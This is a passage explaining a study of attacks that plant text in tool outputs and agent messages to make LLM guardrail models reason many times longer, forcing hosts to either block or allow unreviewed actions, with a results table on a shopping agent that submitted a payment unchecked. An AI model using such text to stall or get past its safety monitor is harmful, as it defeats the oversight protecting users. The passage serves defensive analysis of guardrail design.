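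Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, tested this by placing text in material that agents read. The text made the safety analysis of eight models acting as guardrails 13 to 63 times as long as normal. Claude 3.5 Haiku's analysis reached about 62,000 characters. The decoy problem from *OverThink* lengthened its analysis by only 15%, apparently because a guardrail judges the action and doesn't work on unrelated puzzles.

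The most relevant test for third-party tools used several LangGraph agents that shared one guardrail service. Hostile text in a tool's output made the guardrail take about ten times as long on average. When the text came in a message between agents, one review took 12 minutes, 148 times the normal duration. Agents with harmless work waited about two minutes for the guardrail, and the system completed 23% less work in the same time.

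A host that sets a time limit on the guardrail must decide whether to allow or block an action if the review doesn't finish in time. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested both options with a web agent on ten shopping tasks, using a 30-second limit.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Guardrail time per step | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 5 |
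| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

When the host allowed unreviewed actions, the agent completed a checkout even though 10 of the 11 reviews had timed out, and it submitted the payment without a safety check. The host rejected 34 of 55 actions when it blocked unreviewed ones. A cap on the guardrail's tokens creates the same choice. In the LangGraph test, a guardrail that ran out of tokens let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked.

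With only ten tasks, differences of one or two completed tasks could easily be chance. The timing figures are also odd, since the set-up without a time limit has five timeouts and the one that blocks after 30 seconds has steps of 57.5 seconds. The failure on the payment is more informative than the averages because it is a concrete example of what an unreviewed action can be.

Using a stronger model is not a clear solution either. The researchers argue that more capable guardrails produce longer loops because they follow instructions more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the web test, the same text made GPT-4o-mini 28 times slower and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 seven times slower.

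A guardrail that writes little may be safer. ShieldAgent, a small model trained to give a brief analysis and a verdict, normally wrote about 170 tokens per check and largely resisted the hostile text. The researchers reached an 18-fold increase only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, which someone who controls only a tool's text could not do. A short verdict may miss dangers that a longer analysis would catch, and the study didn't compare their accuracy.

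The host could also handle unreviewed actions differently depending on their risk, letting a weather lookup proceed but holding a payment until a person approves it. Harmless work would then continue during an attack, with some interruptions for the user. But if the agent is caught in a loop of weather lookups, the guardrail reviews each one and uses more tokens. An execution budget therefore has to count the guardrail's tokens as well as the agent's.
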